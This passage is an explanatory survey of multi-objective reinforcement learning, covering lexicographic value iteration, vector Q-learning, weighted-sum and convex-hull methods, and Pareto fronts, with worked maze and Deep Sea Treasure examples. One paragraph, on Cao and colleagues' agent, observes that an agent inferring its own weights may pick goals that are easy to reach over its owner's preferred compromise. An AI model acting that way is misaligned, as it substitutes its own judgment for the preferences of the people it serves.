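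The proof of the first conclusion starts with any policy and its values. T uses the best action in each state, so applying T can't make these values worse. By condition 4, applying it repeatedly can't make them worse either. By condition 6, the values then approach the unique values that T leaves unchanged. By condition 3, this limit is at least as good as the starting values. Since the starting policy was arbitrary, no policy does better than this limit.

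Condition 3 needs stating because taking limits can conflict with a lexicographic order. The vectors (0.9, 5), (0.99, 5), (0.999, 5), … have the limit (1, 5). They are all below (1, 0) in the lexicographic order, but their limit is above it. Even (1, −100) is above every vector in the sequence, so no finite second component gives the least upper bound. Gabor and colleagues add −∞ and +∞ to the number line to deal with such sets, and they warn in the abstract that closeness defined by ordinary limits and closeness defined by the order are in general incompatible. The theorem requires no more compatibility than condition 3, which a lexicographic order satisfies. In a sequence that never decreases in this order, the limit is above the first term if the first component ever rises. If the first component stays the same, the second component decides the order and can't fall, so the limit is not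 below the first term.

### Why the usual proof fails

With a single reward, condition 6 follows from condition 5, so it doesn't have to be assumed. Value iteration is a contraction, so all guesses at the values converge to the same values. For example, if two guesses differ by at most 10 and γ is 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after one round and by less than 0.1 after 44.

This argument holds only if taking the "max" does not undo the shrinking. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) states the requirement generally. An operation that summarises several numbers must be a non-expansion, which means that changing each number by at most some amount changes the result by no more than that amount. The maximum, minimum, mean and median all qualify, but the mode (the most frequent value) does not, because a tiny change in the numbers can make it jump.

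Littman and Szepesvári allowed any non-expansion in place of the "max" and proved a general convergence theorem. The theorem reduces the question of whether a learner converges, when it updates one entry at a time from samples, to the simpler question of whether the corresponding value iteration converges. Ordinary Q-learning, two-player games and worst-case problems are special cases.

The lexicographic maximum is not a non-expansion. Consider two actions with the values (0, 10) and (d, 0). If d is −0.001, the maximum is (0, 10). If d is 0.001, the maximum is (0.001, 0). A change of 0.002 in the input has lowered the second component of the result by 10. The same problem occurs under any norm, because as the two values of d approach zero from either side, the distance between the inputs shrinks to zero while the results stay about as far apart as (0, 10) and (0, 0).

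In a learning problem, d is the difference between two estimates, which always contain small errors. An error of 0.001 in the first component can therefore change the second by 10, and the agent passes this change on to the entries of earlier states.

### One component at a time

Gabor and colleagues replaced the contraction proof with what they call successive componentwise analysis, which requires each component of the operator's output to depend only on the same component of its input. For example, future carrots must not affect the expected amount of hay from an action. Expected discounted sums meet this requirement.

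The highest vector in a lexicographic order always has the largest first component. T therefore updates the first components as ordinary value iteration does, and they converge. In each state, the first components determine which actions are best on the first objective. Gabor and colleagues argue that this set of actions must stop changing after enough rounds, because the number of actions is finite. From then on, T updates the second components like value iteration in a smaller problem that allows only the actions in the set. This is again a contraction, so the second components converge too. The same argument applies to a third objective, using the actions that are best on the first two, and so on.

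The argument correctly shows that only one set of values satisfies the Bellman equation, but not that value iteration always converges to those values, because the set of best actions can stop changing while some are still missing. Suppose an animal can take 1 unit of hay at once and finish, or enter a room that gives 0.1 units at every step forever, starting immediately. With γ = 0.9, both options are worth exactly 1 in hay. The room also gives 10 carrots on entry, so the animal should prefer it.

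Value iteration that starts from zero estimates the room's hay at 1 − 0.9^n after n rounds, which is 0.88 after 20 rounds and 0.995 after 50, but never quite 1. Taking the single unit is therefore the only action that maximizes hay in every round, so the carrots never affect the choice. The value converges to (1, 0) instead of (1, 10).

For discounted MDPs the theorem's three conclusions still hold, because policy improvement can replace value iteration. One starts with any policy, calculates its exact values, and switches to whichever actions rank higher under them. Each switch produces a better policy, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must stop. It can stop only at values that T leaves unchanged, and there is only one such set of values, so every starting policy leads to it. In the example, the exact calculation gives the room's hay a value of 1 straight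 away, so the two options tie and the animal goes in for the carrots.

Whether policy improvement reaches the best policy depends on the setting. In his thesis, Szepesvari shows that it may stop short in single-cost problems whose costs can only grow over time, even when the problem is finite.

Later theory also supports the 1998 conclusions. Shakerinava and colleagues find that optimal policies for lexicographic MDPs keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, whereas optimal policies for constrained MDPs do not. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that some learning algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies. A simple precaution against the problem with the room is to treat two actions as tied when their first components differ by less than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the room would join the set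 of best actions after 44 rounds, but the agent would also ignore real differences smaller than 0.01.

### The learning rules

In the vector form of Q-learning, each entry of the table has two components, Q₁ and Q₂. The agent updates the first by the ordinary Q-learning rule. For the second, it first finds A₁(s′), the set of actions in the next state with the highest Q₁:

Q₂(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q₂(s, a) + α · [ r₂ + γ · max over b in A₁(s′) of Q₂(s′, b) ]

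The method differs from two ordinary Q-learners run side by side only in that it takes the second maximum over A₁(s′) instead of over all actions. Gabor and colleagues describe the version without this restriction as erroneous.

The guinea pig's maze shows the problem. Suppose the animal puts hay first and there is no discounting. At the junction, A₁ contains only place 1, so the correct value of the junction is (1, 0). The erroneous rule combines the hay from place 1 with the carrot from place 2, giving (1, 1), which no place offers. Suppose there is also a side room off the corridor before the junction, with 1 unit of hay and half a carrot. Under the correct rule, the animal compares (1, 0.5) with (1, 0) and enters the side room. Under the erroneous rule, it compares (1, 0.5) with (1, 1) and walks on to the junction, where it puts hay first, goes to place 1 and gets no carrot.

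Separately trained learners had a similar problem in Laroche and colleagues' waiting example, where each learned as if it would control the agent later. In the 1998 rule, the second component depends on what the agent will actually do, given its priorities. The first component needs no such correction, because the second objective can never overrule the first.

Gabor and colleagues expected that analyzing the components one after another would show that this rule converges "in general", but they did not write out a proof. Random rewards are an obstacle. Suppose one action always brings 1 unit of hay and another brings 0 or 2 units with equal probability. Their true values are equal, but the estimate for the second action keeps moving around 1 and will rarely equal the first exactly. The set A₁ therefore almost always contains only one of the two actions, and recent luck determines which.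 The choice should depend on the carrots, but they have little influence on it. Lower learning rates make the fluctuations smaller, but even a very small difference breaks the tie.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, write that the few earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. This is too strong for a plain lexicographic order over discounted sums, where the equation does hold, but fair once the first reward has a cap. Two different amounts of food can then both reach the cap and tie, so raising the value of a later state can lower the rank of the action that leads to it, which violates condition 4.

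### When the agent prepares for the worst

The second learning rule in the paper concerns an agent that judges each action by its worst possible outcome. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced a version of Q-learning for this purpose, called Q-hat learning, which finds policies that minimise the worst-case total discounted cost. Stated for rewards, its update is

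Q(s, a) ← min { Q(s, a), r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) }

An entry falls when an outcome is worse than the agent expected, and otherwise stays the same. The agent doesn't need a learning rate, because it isn't estimating an average. The entries must start at or above their correct values. Bad outcomes then lower them, but never below the correct values, so they converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

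With two components, this protection disappears. In the version that Gabor and colleagues analyse, the second component follows the same rule, with the maximum taken over A₁(s′):

Q₂(s, a) ← min { Q₂(s, a), r₂ + γ · max over b in A₁(s′) of Q₂(s′, b) }

Early in learning, A₁(s′) may contain the wrong actions because the estimates of the first components are still too high. Suppose the correct values of two actions in the next state are (1, 5) for b and (0, 0) for c. The agent's estimate for b is already correct, but its estimate for c is still (2, 0), so it ranks c best on the first objective. When it updates the action that led to this state, with r₂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, it sets that action's second component to 0.9 × 0 = 0. Once the estimate for c falls to (0, 0), b ranks best, and the second component should be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But the rule only allows the component to fall, so it stays at 0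 permanently.

The second components in this example were all correct at the start, so a better initial guess for them wouldn't have helped. Errors in the first components, which must start at or above their correct values in Q-hat learning, caused the failure. Ordinary vector Q-learning can recover from the same errors because its entries can rise again.

Gabor and colleagues concluded that the second and later components need a different learning rule in worst-case problems. They turned to adaptive real-time dynamic programming (ARTDP), in which the agent builds a model while it acts. For the worst case, the model only has to record which next states each action can lead to and with what rewards, not how likely those states are. The agent recalculates values from this model, so they can go up as well as down, and optimistic starting values are unnecessary. The componentwise argument led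 them to expect this method to converge as long as the agent explores enough.

### Tic-tac-toe

Gabor and colleagues tested the method on tic-tac-toe. The first component was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second counted the steps, which the learner had to minimise. Because a game has only three possible results, many moves tie on the first component, and the learner then uses the second to choose between them. As a side effect, a learner that can't avoid losing prefers to lose quickly. They note that a simple change to the order would make it hurry only from winning positions and prolong the game from the others.

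The learner moved first and always took the action that looked best, without deliberate exploration. It trained against five opponents that mixed perfect and random play in different proportions. Gabor and colleagues compared it with an ordinary ARTDP learner that had only the win-or-draw objective and trained against the same opponents. After training, they searched every line of play that an opponent could force on each learner and calculated the share of endings in which the learner had not lost.

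| Randomness of the training opponent | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objective: share of endings not lost | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Two objectives: share of endings not lost | 0.85 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| One objective: average steps to a win | 3.55 | 4.2 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Two objectives: average steps to a win | 3.59 | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

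The learner with two objectives lost far fewer games, which is odd at first sight, because the second objective gives no credit for avoiding a loss. It also won almost a full step sooner against four of the five opponents. The steps are presumably the learner's own moves, since the averages are close to three, the fewest moves in which anyone can win. The exception was the learner that trained against the perfect opponent, which took slightly longer to win with two objectives than with one, although Gabor and colleagues describe the games as consistently shorter with two.

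Gabor and colleagues attributed the better results to exploration. The second component of every entry started at 0, as if the game would end immediately. Moves the learner had already tried had a positive number of steps, so an untried move looked quicker than a tried one when the two tied on the first objective. The second objective therefore led the learner to try new moves and explore more of the game.

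To check this, they gave the single-objective learner two standard exploration methods. The first, ε-greedy, chooses the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and another action at random with probability ε, and ε falls over time. The second, Boltzmann exploration, also makes random choices but favours actions with higher values. With exploration, the single-objective learner did about as well as the one with two objectives, so the experiment gives no evidence that a lexicographic order helps an agent to win. It gives some evidence that the second objective shortens games, but that evidence is weaker than it appears from the table because Gabor and colleagues don't report separately how long the exploring learner took to win.

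The perfect opponent provided poor training in both cases. It never makes a mistake, so a learner that doesn't explore sees only a small part of the game and never practices the positions that follow an error. The later search included those positions, and even the learner with two objectives lost 15% of its endings.

Over roughly 20,000 training games against two of the partly random opponents, exploration also made the learner with two objectives improve slightly more slowly at first, though this learner later reached a better policy. Gabor and colleagues wanted more experiments before relying on that pattern.

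Tic-tac-toe is also an easy case for the ordering. A game lasts at most nine moves, so once the learner's model is complete, a few rounds of recalculation give the exact first component of every position's value. Moves that should tie therefore tie exactly, unlike in the room example, where the value for hay only approaches 1. The test doesn't show how well the method handles long tasks or noisy rewards, where near-ties would be common and exact ties rare.

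## Weighted sums of rewards, with fixed, changing and unknown weights

A weighted sum sets a rate of exchange between hay and carrot, whereas under a lexicographic order no amount of carrot can make up for any loss of hay. With weights of 0.75 for hay and 0.25 for carrot, an animal will give up one unit of hay for anything over three units of carrot. Only the ratio of the weights affects its choices, so one can assume the weights add up to 1.

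Barrett and Narayanan give the guinea pigs in their maze different tastes. Chester likes only hay, so his weights are 1 for hay and 0 for carrot. Milo likes only carrot, and Louis likes both equally. Louis therefore goes to place 3, the compromise that neither lexicographic order reaches.

### Fixed weights and one discount factor

If the weights w never change, the score of a policy's value vector is

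w · E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] = E[ w·r₀ + γ w·r₁ + γ² w·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the reward vectors at successive steps, E is the expected value, and the dot multiplies each component by its weight and adds the results. The right-hand side is the value of the same policy in an ordinary MDP whose reward is the single number w·r. A designer can therefore apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and run any standard algorithm. The usual guarantees still hold: some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, value iteration is a contraction, and Q-learning converges under its usual conditions. Small errors in the scores also stay small, unlike under a lexicographic order.

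If every weight is positive, the winning policy is also Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would score higher. This can fail when a weight is zero. For example, if the maze had a side room with one unit of hay and half a carrot, Chester wouldn't care whether he went there or to place 1.

A weighted sum depends on the scale of each reward, as the sum of separate learners' Q-values did. This is a problem when developers train language models on several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for brevity. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The training algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and each word over a limit subtracts 0.01. With equal weights,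 a correct answer that is 200 words over the limit gets −1 and a wrong one within the limit gets 0, so training favours the wrong one. Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales both rewards equally. Developers can instead divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding, but the effective weights then change as the model improves. When half the answers are correct, the standard deviation of the correctness reward is 0.5, and when 99% are correct it is about 0.1, so the correctness reward is weighted about five times as heavily as before.

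### Different discount factors

The equation above requires the same γ for every component. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give reasons why a designer might want different values. For example, the cost of computing power falls exponentially as processors improve, while the value of future money falls at a rate set by the interest rate, and the two rates are unrelated.

Suppose a process has one state and two actions, both available at every step. Action A gives 1 unit of a reward with discount factor 0.9. Action B gives 2 units of a different reward with discount factor 0.5. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

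| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value of A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Discounted value of B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent should take B at steps 0 and 1 and A from step 2 onwards, for a total of 2 + 1 + 8.1 = 11.1. Always taking A gives 10, always taking B gives 4, and choosing between them with fixed probabilities gives a total between 4 and 10. The best action changes although the state never does, and the best stationary policy falls 1.1 short of the optimum. Feinberg and Shwartz set out the theory of such problems in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994). They showed that such a gap can exist even with finitely many states and actions, and that randomising doesn't always close it.

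This happens because the fast-fading reward loses weight relative to the other. After n steps, its relative weight is (5/9)^n times its initial value, so the agent in effect has new weights at every step. Including the step number in the state makes the problem ordinary again, but the number of states becomes infinite. Both rewards then have the discount factor 0.9, and B's reward itself shrinks with each step, from 2 to 1.11, 0.62 and so on.

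Feinberg and Shwartz proved that a finite problem nevertheless has an optimal policy that stops changing after some step N. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, reviews their method for finding N. The first step is to find the smallest loss that one wrong action can cause on the slowest-fading reward alone, which is 1 in the example. This loss is then compared with the most that the other rewards could still contribute. An endless run of B is worth 4 at the start, but relative to the slow reward this falls to 2.22, 1.23 and 0.69 after one, two and three steps. Because 0.69 is below 1, B can never make up for a loss on the slow reward from step 3 onwards, so the agent takes A. Working backwards from step 3 gives the earlier actions, which are B, B and A.

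When several actions are equally good for the slowest-fading reward, the agent chooses among them by the next slowest, and so on. A weighted sum with unequal discounts therefore becomes a lexicographic order in the long run. This may take several steps. If B also gave 0.99 units of the slow reward, A's advantage on that reward would be only 0.01 per step, and the agent should keep taking B until step 9.

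Combining a discounted reward with a long-run average is even harder, because an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose A's reward counts only through its average per step, while B's keeps its discount factor of 0.5. If the agent takes B for any finite number of steps and then A forever, the average is still 1. Each extra step of B adds a little to the total, so switching later is always better, but an agent that never switches has an average of 0.

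*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) extends the theory to problems with limits on some of the discounted sums. The optimal policy again becomes stationary and deterministic from some step on. Before that step it may have to randomise, but this requires no more extra actions than there are limits.

Some designers avoid policies that depend on the time because they are awkward to store. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) consider only stationary deterministic policies for an agent with limited resources. They find these policies by mixed integer programming, a form of optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers. In the example with A and B, such an agent would always take A and get 10 instead of 11.1.

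### Changing weights

Weights can also change because the agent's users change their minds. An agent that has learned only weighted scores then has to start again. For example, if its table lists the value of going to place 3 as 0.6 for Louis, the agent can't tell how much of that value comes from hay, so it can't work out what the same trip is worth to Chester.

*Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) solves this by storing value vectors, so that a stored policy can be rescored for any new weights with one multiplication per component. The method also relies on the fact that a few policies may cover the infinitely many possible weights well. In the maze, with a weight of w for hay and 1 − w for carrot, the scores of places 1 to 4 are w, 1 − w, 0.6 and 0.4 + 0.3w. Each score is a straight line in w, and the best achievable score at any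 w is the value of the highest line there. Only the lines for places 1, 2 and 3 are needed to describe it, because place 4's line is never the highest. It comes closest at w = 0.6, where it reaches 0.58 against 0.6.

Natarajan worked on a later version of the method with Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, who describe the original procedure. When new weights arrive, the agent scores every stored policy under them, starts from the best one and continues learning from there. Afterwards it stores the new policy only if its score exceeds that of the starting policy by more than a set threshold. (They maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, which is equally linear in the weights.)

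Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the agent has learned only to go to place 3. If the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, the stored policy scores 0.6. Further learning finds place 1, which scores 0.8, so the agent stores that policy too. If the weights had changed to 0.62 and 0.38 instead, place 1 would have scored only 0.62, and the agent would have gone there for the time being without storing the policy. A higher threshold saves memory but gives the agent poorer starting points later.

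Natarajan and Tadepalli tested the method on a version of Buridan's ass and on network routing, and found in both that a small number of policies covered the weights well. Routing is a natural use because its priorities change in practice. Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon (2025), in *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning*, give the example of a network of battery-powered sensors, where emergency alerts have to arrive reliably but routine monitoring should save energy. They use Q-learning with several objectives and distribute it over the network instead of relying on a central controller.

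Starting from an old policy does not always help, though. Mehta and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified strategy game in which a peasant collects wood and gold and fights off enemies. The agent practised with up to ten random sets of weights and was then tested with all weights at 0.5. After practice with one set, the agent with a single table of values learned the test task more slowly than it would have from scratch, because it first had to unlearn behaviour that suited the old weights. It improved with more practice sets, but an agent that kept only its model of how the game works and discarded its policies did slightly better.

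A hierarchical agent avoided the problem. It split the game into subtasks such as walking to a given place, and the best way to walk there didn't depend on the value of gold. After one practice set it learned the test task very quickly, and it did better with stored policies than with the model alone. The journal version by Mehta and colleagues (2008) reports significant benefits for both kinds of agent, and larger ones for the hierarchical kind. Stored policies thus seem most useful when much of the behaviour stays the same under different weights, or when the agent already has a varied collection to start from.

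### Unknown weights

Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent builds its collection as weights come up. Barrett and Narayanan compute the complete collection before anyone chooses any weights. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, keeps a set of vectors for each state and action, written Q̊(s, a), and updates it by

Q̊(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ · hull ( ⋃ over b of Q̊(s′, b) ) ]

The union ⋃ collects the vectors of all actions b in the next state. The hull operation, which replaces the "max" of ordinary value iteration, then keeps only the vectors that are optimal for some choice of weights. The algorithm multiplies these vectors by γ and adds the reward vector to each.

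At the junction in the maze, the pooled set is [1, 0], [0, 1], [0.6, 0.6] and [0.7, 0.4]. The hull operation removes [0.7, 0.4]. If the corridor before the junction takes one step and γ is 0.9, the set for walking down the corridor is [0.9, 0], [0, 0.9] and [0.54, 0.54].

The algorithm needs an additional step when an action has random outcomes. Suppose a trapdoor drops the animal with equal probability at this junction or at another one, where it can choose between [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The algorithm averages every vector from one junction with every vector from the other, which gives six combinations. It keeps [1, 0], [0.8, 0.3], [0.3, 0.8] and [0, 1]. It discards the other two, which are both [0.5, 0.5], because no weights make it best to choose hay at one junction and carrot at the other.

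Convex hull value iteration also avoids the error that Mifrani found in White's recursion. Each vector it keeps is the best one for some set of weights. Those weights reduce the problem to an ordinary scalar one, in which a single stationary policy is optimal from every state. The vector therefore belongs to a policy that the agent can follow.

Barrett and Narayanan prove the algorithm correct by fixing any weights w and tracking the best weighted score through one update. The hull operation leaves this score unchanged because it removes only vectors that lose for all weights. When the update averages over next states, the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima, because the agent chooses separately in each state. (The two differ for separate learners that share one action, which is why the agent between two meals waited forever.) The score therefore follows the ordinary value iteration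 update for the reward w·r. The algorithm thus runs value iteration for all weights at once, and for each of them it converges exactly as fast as ordinary value iteration.

Once it has converged, choosing a policy takes no further learning. In the maze, the animal goes to place 1 if its weight for hay is above 0.6, to place 2 if it is below 0.4, and to place 3 if it is in between. An animal with a weight of 0.61 makes the same choice as one that puts hay first in a lexicographic order. No weight makes place 4 the best choice, which matters only to someone whose preferences can't be described by a weighted sum.

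An observer can also infer a guinea pig's weights from its choices. If the animal knows the maze, chooses rationally and runs to place 3, its weight for hay is between 0.4 and 0.6. Observing more choices, in this maze or another, can narrow the range.

Barrett and Narayanan point out that the weights can also be probabilities instead of preferences. If an agent knows that only one of two components counts, and thinks it is hay with probability 0.7, its expected reward is a weighted sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to act on beliefs about a hidden part of the state. It is a special case because the hidden part never changes.

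Convex hull value iteration can also handle a different discount factor γ for each component of the vectors, which Barrett and Narayanan suggest as an extension for modelling human impatience. The agent then has to multiply each weight by the corresponding discount factor after every step, but the sets already contain the best continuation for the new weights. However, the sets may become infinite. In the example with actions A and B, switching from B to A at any given step is best for some weights, so the complete set has infinitely many vectors.

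#### The cost, and a test with six policies

Working with sets of vectors takes a lot of computation. With n vectors in each set and d objectives, the straightforward way of combining two sets multiplies the work of an ordinary update by up to about n^(2⌊d/2⌋), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. With 20 vectors per set, this factor is 160,000 for four objectives and 64 million for six. Faster methods exist for two and three objectives. The sets can also become very large, since in the worst case every deterministic policy is best for some weights. A problem with ten states and four actions in each has over a million such policies.

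Barrett and Narayanan think the amount of computation is manageable for up to about five objectives, and they suggest two ways to reduce it. First, the algorithm can discard more vectors if something is known about the weights. If hay is worth at least twice as much as carrot, for instance, only place 1 remains. Second, the algorithm can record why it kept or discarded each vector. In the next round, when the vectors have moved only slightly, it checks whether those reasons still hold before it computes a hull again.

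They tested the algorithm on a small grid like the map of a strategy game. An agent starts at home, can pick up two resources, and receives a reward for each one it brings back. Two squares on the grid contain enemies. Each time the agent steps on one, it has a 10% chance of being attacked, in which case it incurs a penalty, loses what it carries and returns home. The reward vector has one component for attacks and one for each resource, and γ is 0.9, so detours cost something. Six policies turned out to be optimal for some non-negative weights:

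| Policy | Resources collected | Enemy squares crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | second | none |
| 2 | both | both |
| 3 | first | first enemy, out and back |
| 4 | both | second enemy only |
| 5 | first | none |
| 6 | first | first enemy, one way |

The list contains choices that a designer could easily overlook, such as crossing an enemy square in only one direction. It also shows that, on this grid, no choice of weights makes it worth collecting both resources while avoiding both enemies. But the grid is tiny, and Barrett and Narayanan report no running times, so the test gives little idea of how the method would perform on larger problems.

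Tables of vector sets also require a limited number of distinct states, which rules out much medical data, since hardly any two patients have the same measurements. In 2012, Daniel Lizotte, Michael Bowling and Susan Murphy published a version that estimates values by linear regression. A regression's predictions depend linearly on the data it is fitted to, so a weighted sum of rewards leads to the same weighted sum of predictions, as long as the best later treatments stay the same. Their algorithm therefore only has to find the weights at which some best treatment changes, and can fill in the values between them. They applied it to data on successive drug treatments for schizophrenia, with symptoms, weight gain and quality of life as the objectives. A doctor could use the result to see which drugs are best for a patient under which priorities, and which are never best.

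### Networks that take the weights as input

Neural networks can handle more states than a table can hold, but storing a separate network for each policy takes a lot of memory. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Natarajan and Tadepalli's method as unworkable when the agent needs such networks, and proposes a single network for all reward weights.

In this design, the network receives the weights together with the state and outputs a vector of Q-values for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. During training, the algorithm draws many sets of weights. Since the reward vector doesn't depend on the weights, the algorithm can use the same recorded step to train the network for any of them. For example, a visit to place 4 yields [0.7, 0.4], which is worth 0.7 to Chester and 0.4 to Milo.

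Training on varied weights appears to help the network handle weights it wasn't trained on. In *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management*, Heo (2025) found that agents trained this way handled different preferences significantly better than agents trained with fixed ones. But a network isn't guaranteed to perform well for all weights, whereas convex hull value iteration is proven to find an optimal policy for every possible set of weights.

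Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, point to another difficulty with the weighted sum itself. As the weight for hay rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the best outcome in the maze jumps from [0.6, 0.6] to [1, 0]. At exactly 0.6, every random mixture of places 3 and 1 has the same score, so the weights don't determine which one the network should learn. No choice of weights gives one of these mixtures a higher score than all the other outcomes.

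Kubo and colleagues therefore still give the network a list of weights, but they use them to weight shortfalls instead of adding up weighted rewards. They measure how far each objective falls short of an ideal value, multiply each shortfall by its weight, and minimise a smooth approximation to the largest weighted shortfall. With an ideal of [1, 1] and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the unsmoothed version of this rule picks about [0.67, 0.5]. The animal gets this on average by going to place 3 five times in six and to place 1 otherwise. For finite problems, they prove that each set of positive weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal vector, and that this vector changes gradually with the weights. The proof doesn't cover the neural version, but on eight standard test tasks that version had the best average rank among recent methods for how much of the Pareto front it covered. The gradual change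 depends on randomised policies, so the objection about choosing a patient's medicine at random applies here too.

All these agents must be given the current weights. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) let the agent infer them. A network takes the recent history as input and produces a probability distribution over possible weights. The agent samples several candidates from this distribution and acts on the one with the highest expected weighted score. In one test, the agent queues for food and must decide whether to wait or push in. It starves if it waits too long, and it loses points for morality if it pushes in. In this and other tests where conditions changed suddenly, the agent did better after the change than agents with fixed weights.

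But the agent infers these weights from its own situation and rewards, without asking anyone what they want. Choosing the candidate with the highest expected score also favours whatever is easy to get. Suppose the candidate weights for hay in the maze are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.7. Their best scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, so the agent chooses 0.7 and goes to place 1, even if its owner would have preferred the compromise. Cao and colleagues add training terms that keep the weights from fluctuating, and one of these discourages the agent from giving weight to goals it can't currently reach. That may suit an agent that has to survive on its own, but an agent that works for somebody else could give up a goal just when it becomes difficult.

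## Searching for the whole Pareto set, and when weighted sums are not enough

No weights for hay and carrot make place 4 the best choice, although no other place is better on both foods. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) treat missing such choices as a fundamental limitation of turning rewards into one number. They argue that a learning system should return a set of policies that approximates the Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues say that which policies to search for depends on what one knows about the user. If the user's preferences are a weighted sum with unknown positive weights, the policies on the convex hull are enough. Otherwise, the user may want a policy that is not on the hull.

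### Deep Sea Treasure

Most later papers use a test called Deep Sea Treasure, which comes from Vamplew and colleagues. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. A submarine starts in the top left square of a grid that is 10 squares wide and 11 deep, and it can move up, down, left or right. The sea floor gets deeper towards the right, and each column has one treasure at the bottom. The reward vector has two components, time and treasure. Every step subtracts 1 from the time component, and reaching a treasure adds its value to the treasure component and ends the run. Nothing is random. The submarine can reach only 60 squares, so a Q-table with four moves per square needs just 240 entries.

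| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

More treasure always takes more steps, so all ten policies are Pareto-optimal among the deterministic ones. A weighted sum in effect subtracts a fixed penalty for each step. At a penalty of 5, the treasure of 124 scores 124 − 95 = 29, the treasure of 50 scores −20 and the treasure of 1 scores −4. At a penalty of 10, the same three score −66, −90 and −9. The best choice switches from the farthest treasure to the nearest at a penalty of about 6.83, and none of the other eight is the best choice at any penalty. At the switch, the farthest and nearest treasures both score −5.8, while the best of the other eight scores −18.5.

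Weighted sums miss part of the front because of its shape. In a plot of treasure against steps for Deep Sea Treasure, the straight line between the two extremes is at 89.8 for 14 steps, but the treasure 14 steps away is worth only 50. Deep Sea Treasure has eight such points below the line, and the maze has one. Other researchers have chosen treasure values that make the front bulge outwards, so that weighted sums can find more of it.

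### What randomising changes

All this seems to contradict a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum for some weights. Gabor and colleagues had already cited this result in 1998. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) revived the point in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which proves that the value vectors of all stationary policies, including randomised ones, form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy in this class is therefore optimal for some non-negative weights.

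If two value vectors are attainable, a stationary policy can attain any point on the line segment between them. One proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying these frequencies by the reward vectors and summing the results gives the policy's value vector. If an agent tosses a possibly biased coin at the start to choose between two policies, its frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, and so is its value vector. A stationary policy can produce the same frequencies by choosing each action with probability equal to its share of the current state's total averaged frequency.

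For example, suppose an animal can eat one unit of hay or one carrot at every step forever, with γ = 0.9. If it tosses a coin once and sticks to the result, it gets [10, 0] or [0, 10], for an average of [5, 5]. If it tosses a coin at every step, it also averages [5, 5], but with much less variation between runs.

Grand-Clément (2026) states in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if all objectives share the same transition probabilities, the attainable value vectors form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, and each corner is the value vector of a stationary deterministic policy. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises a weighted sum whose weights are all positive. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. If each objective had its own transition probabilities, stationary policies might miss part of the front, as they did when two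 rewards had different discount factors.

The two sides are describing different sets of policies. In the maze, the mixture of places 3 and 1 that averages [0.7, 0.45] beats place 4, so if randomised policies are allowed, a weighted sum misses nothing by ignoring place 4. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine that goes to the farthest treasure in 13 runs out of 18 and to the nearest in the other 5 averages 14 steps and 89.8 units of treasure. The deterministic policy that takes 14 steps collects 50. Similar mixtures dominate the deterministic policies for all eight treasures between the nearest and the farthest.

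The answer therefore depends on whether randomising is acceptable. It may be for a company that sends out a submarine every day and cares only about averages, but a crew with enough air for 14 steps can't use a policy that usually takes 19, whatever its average.

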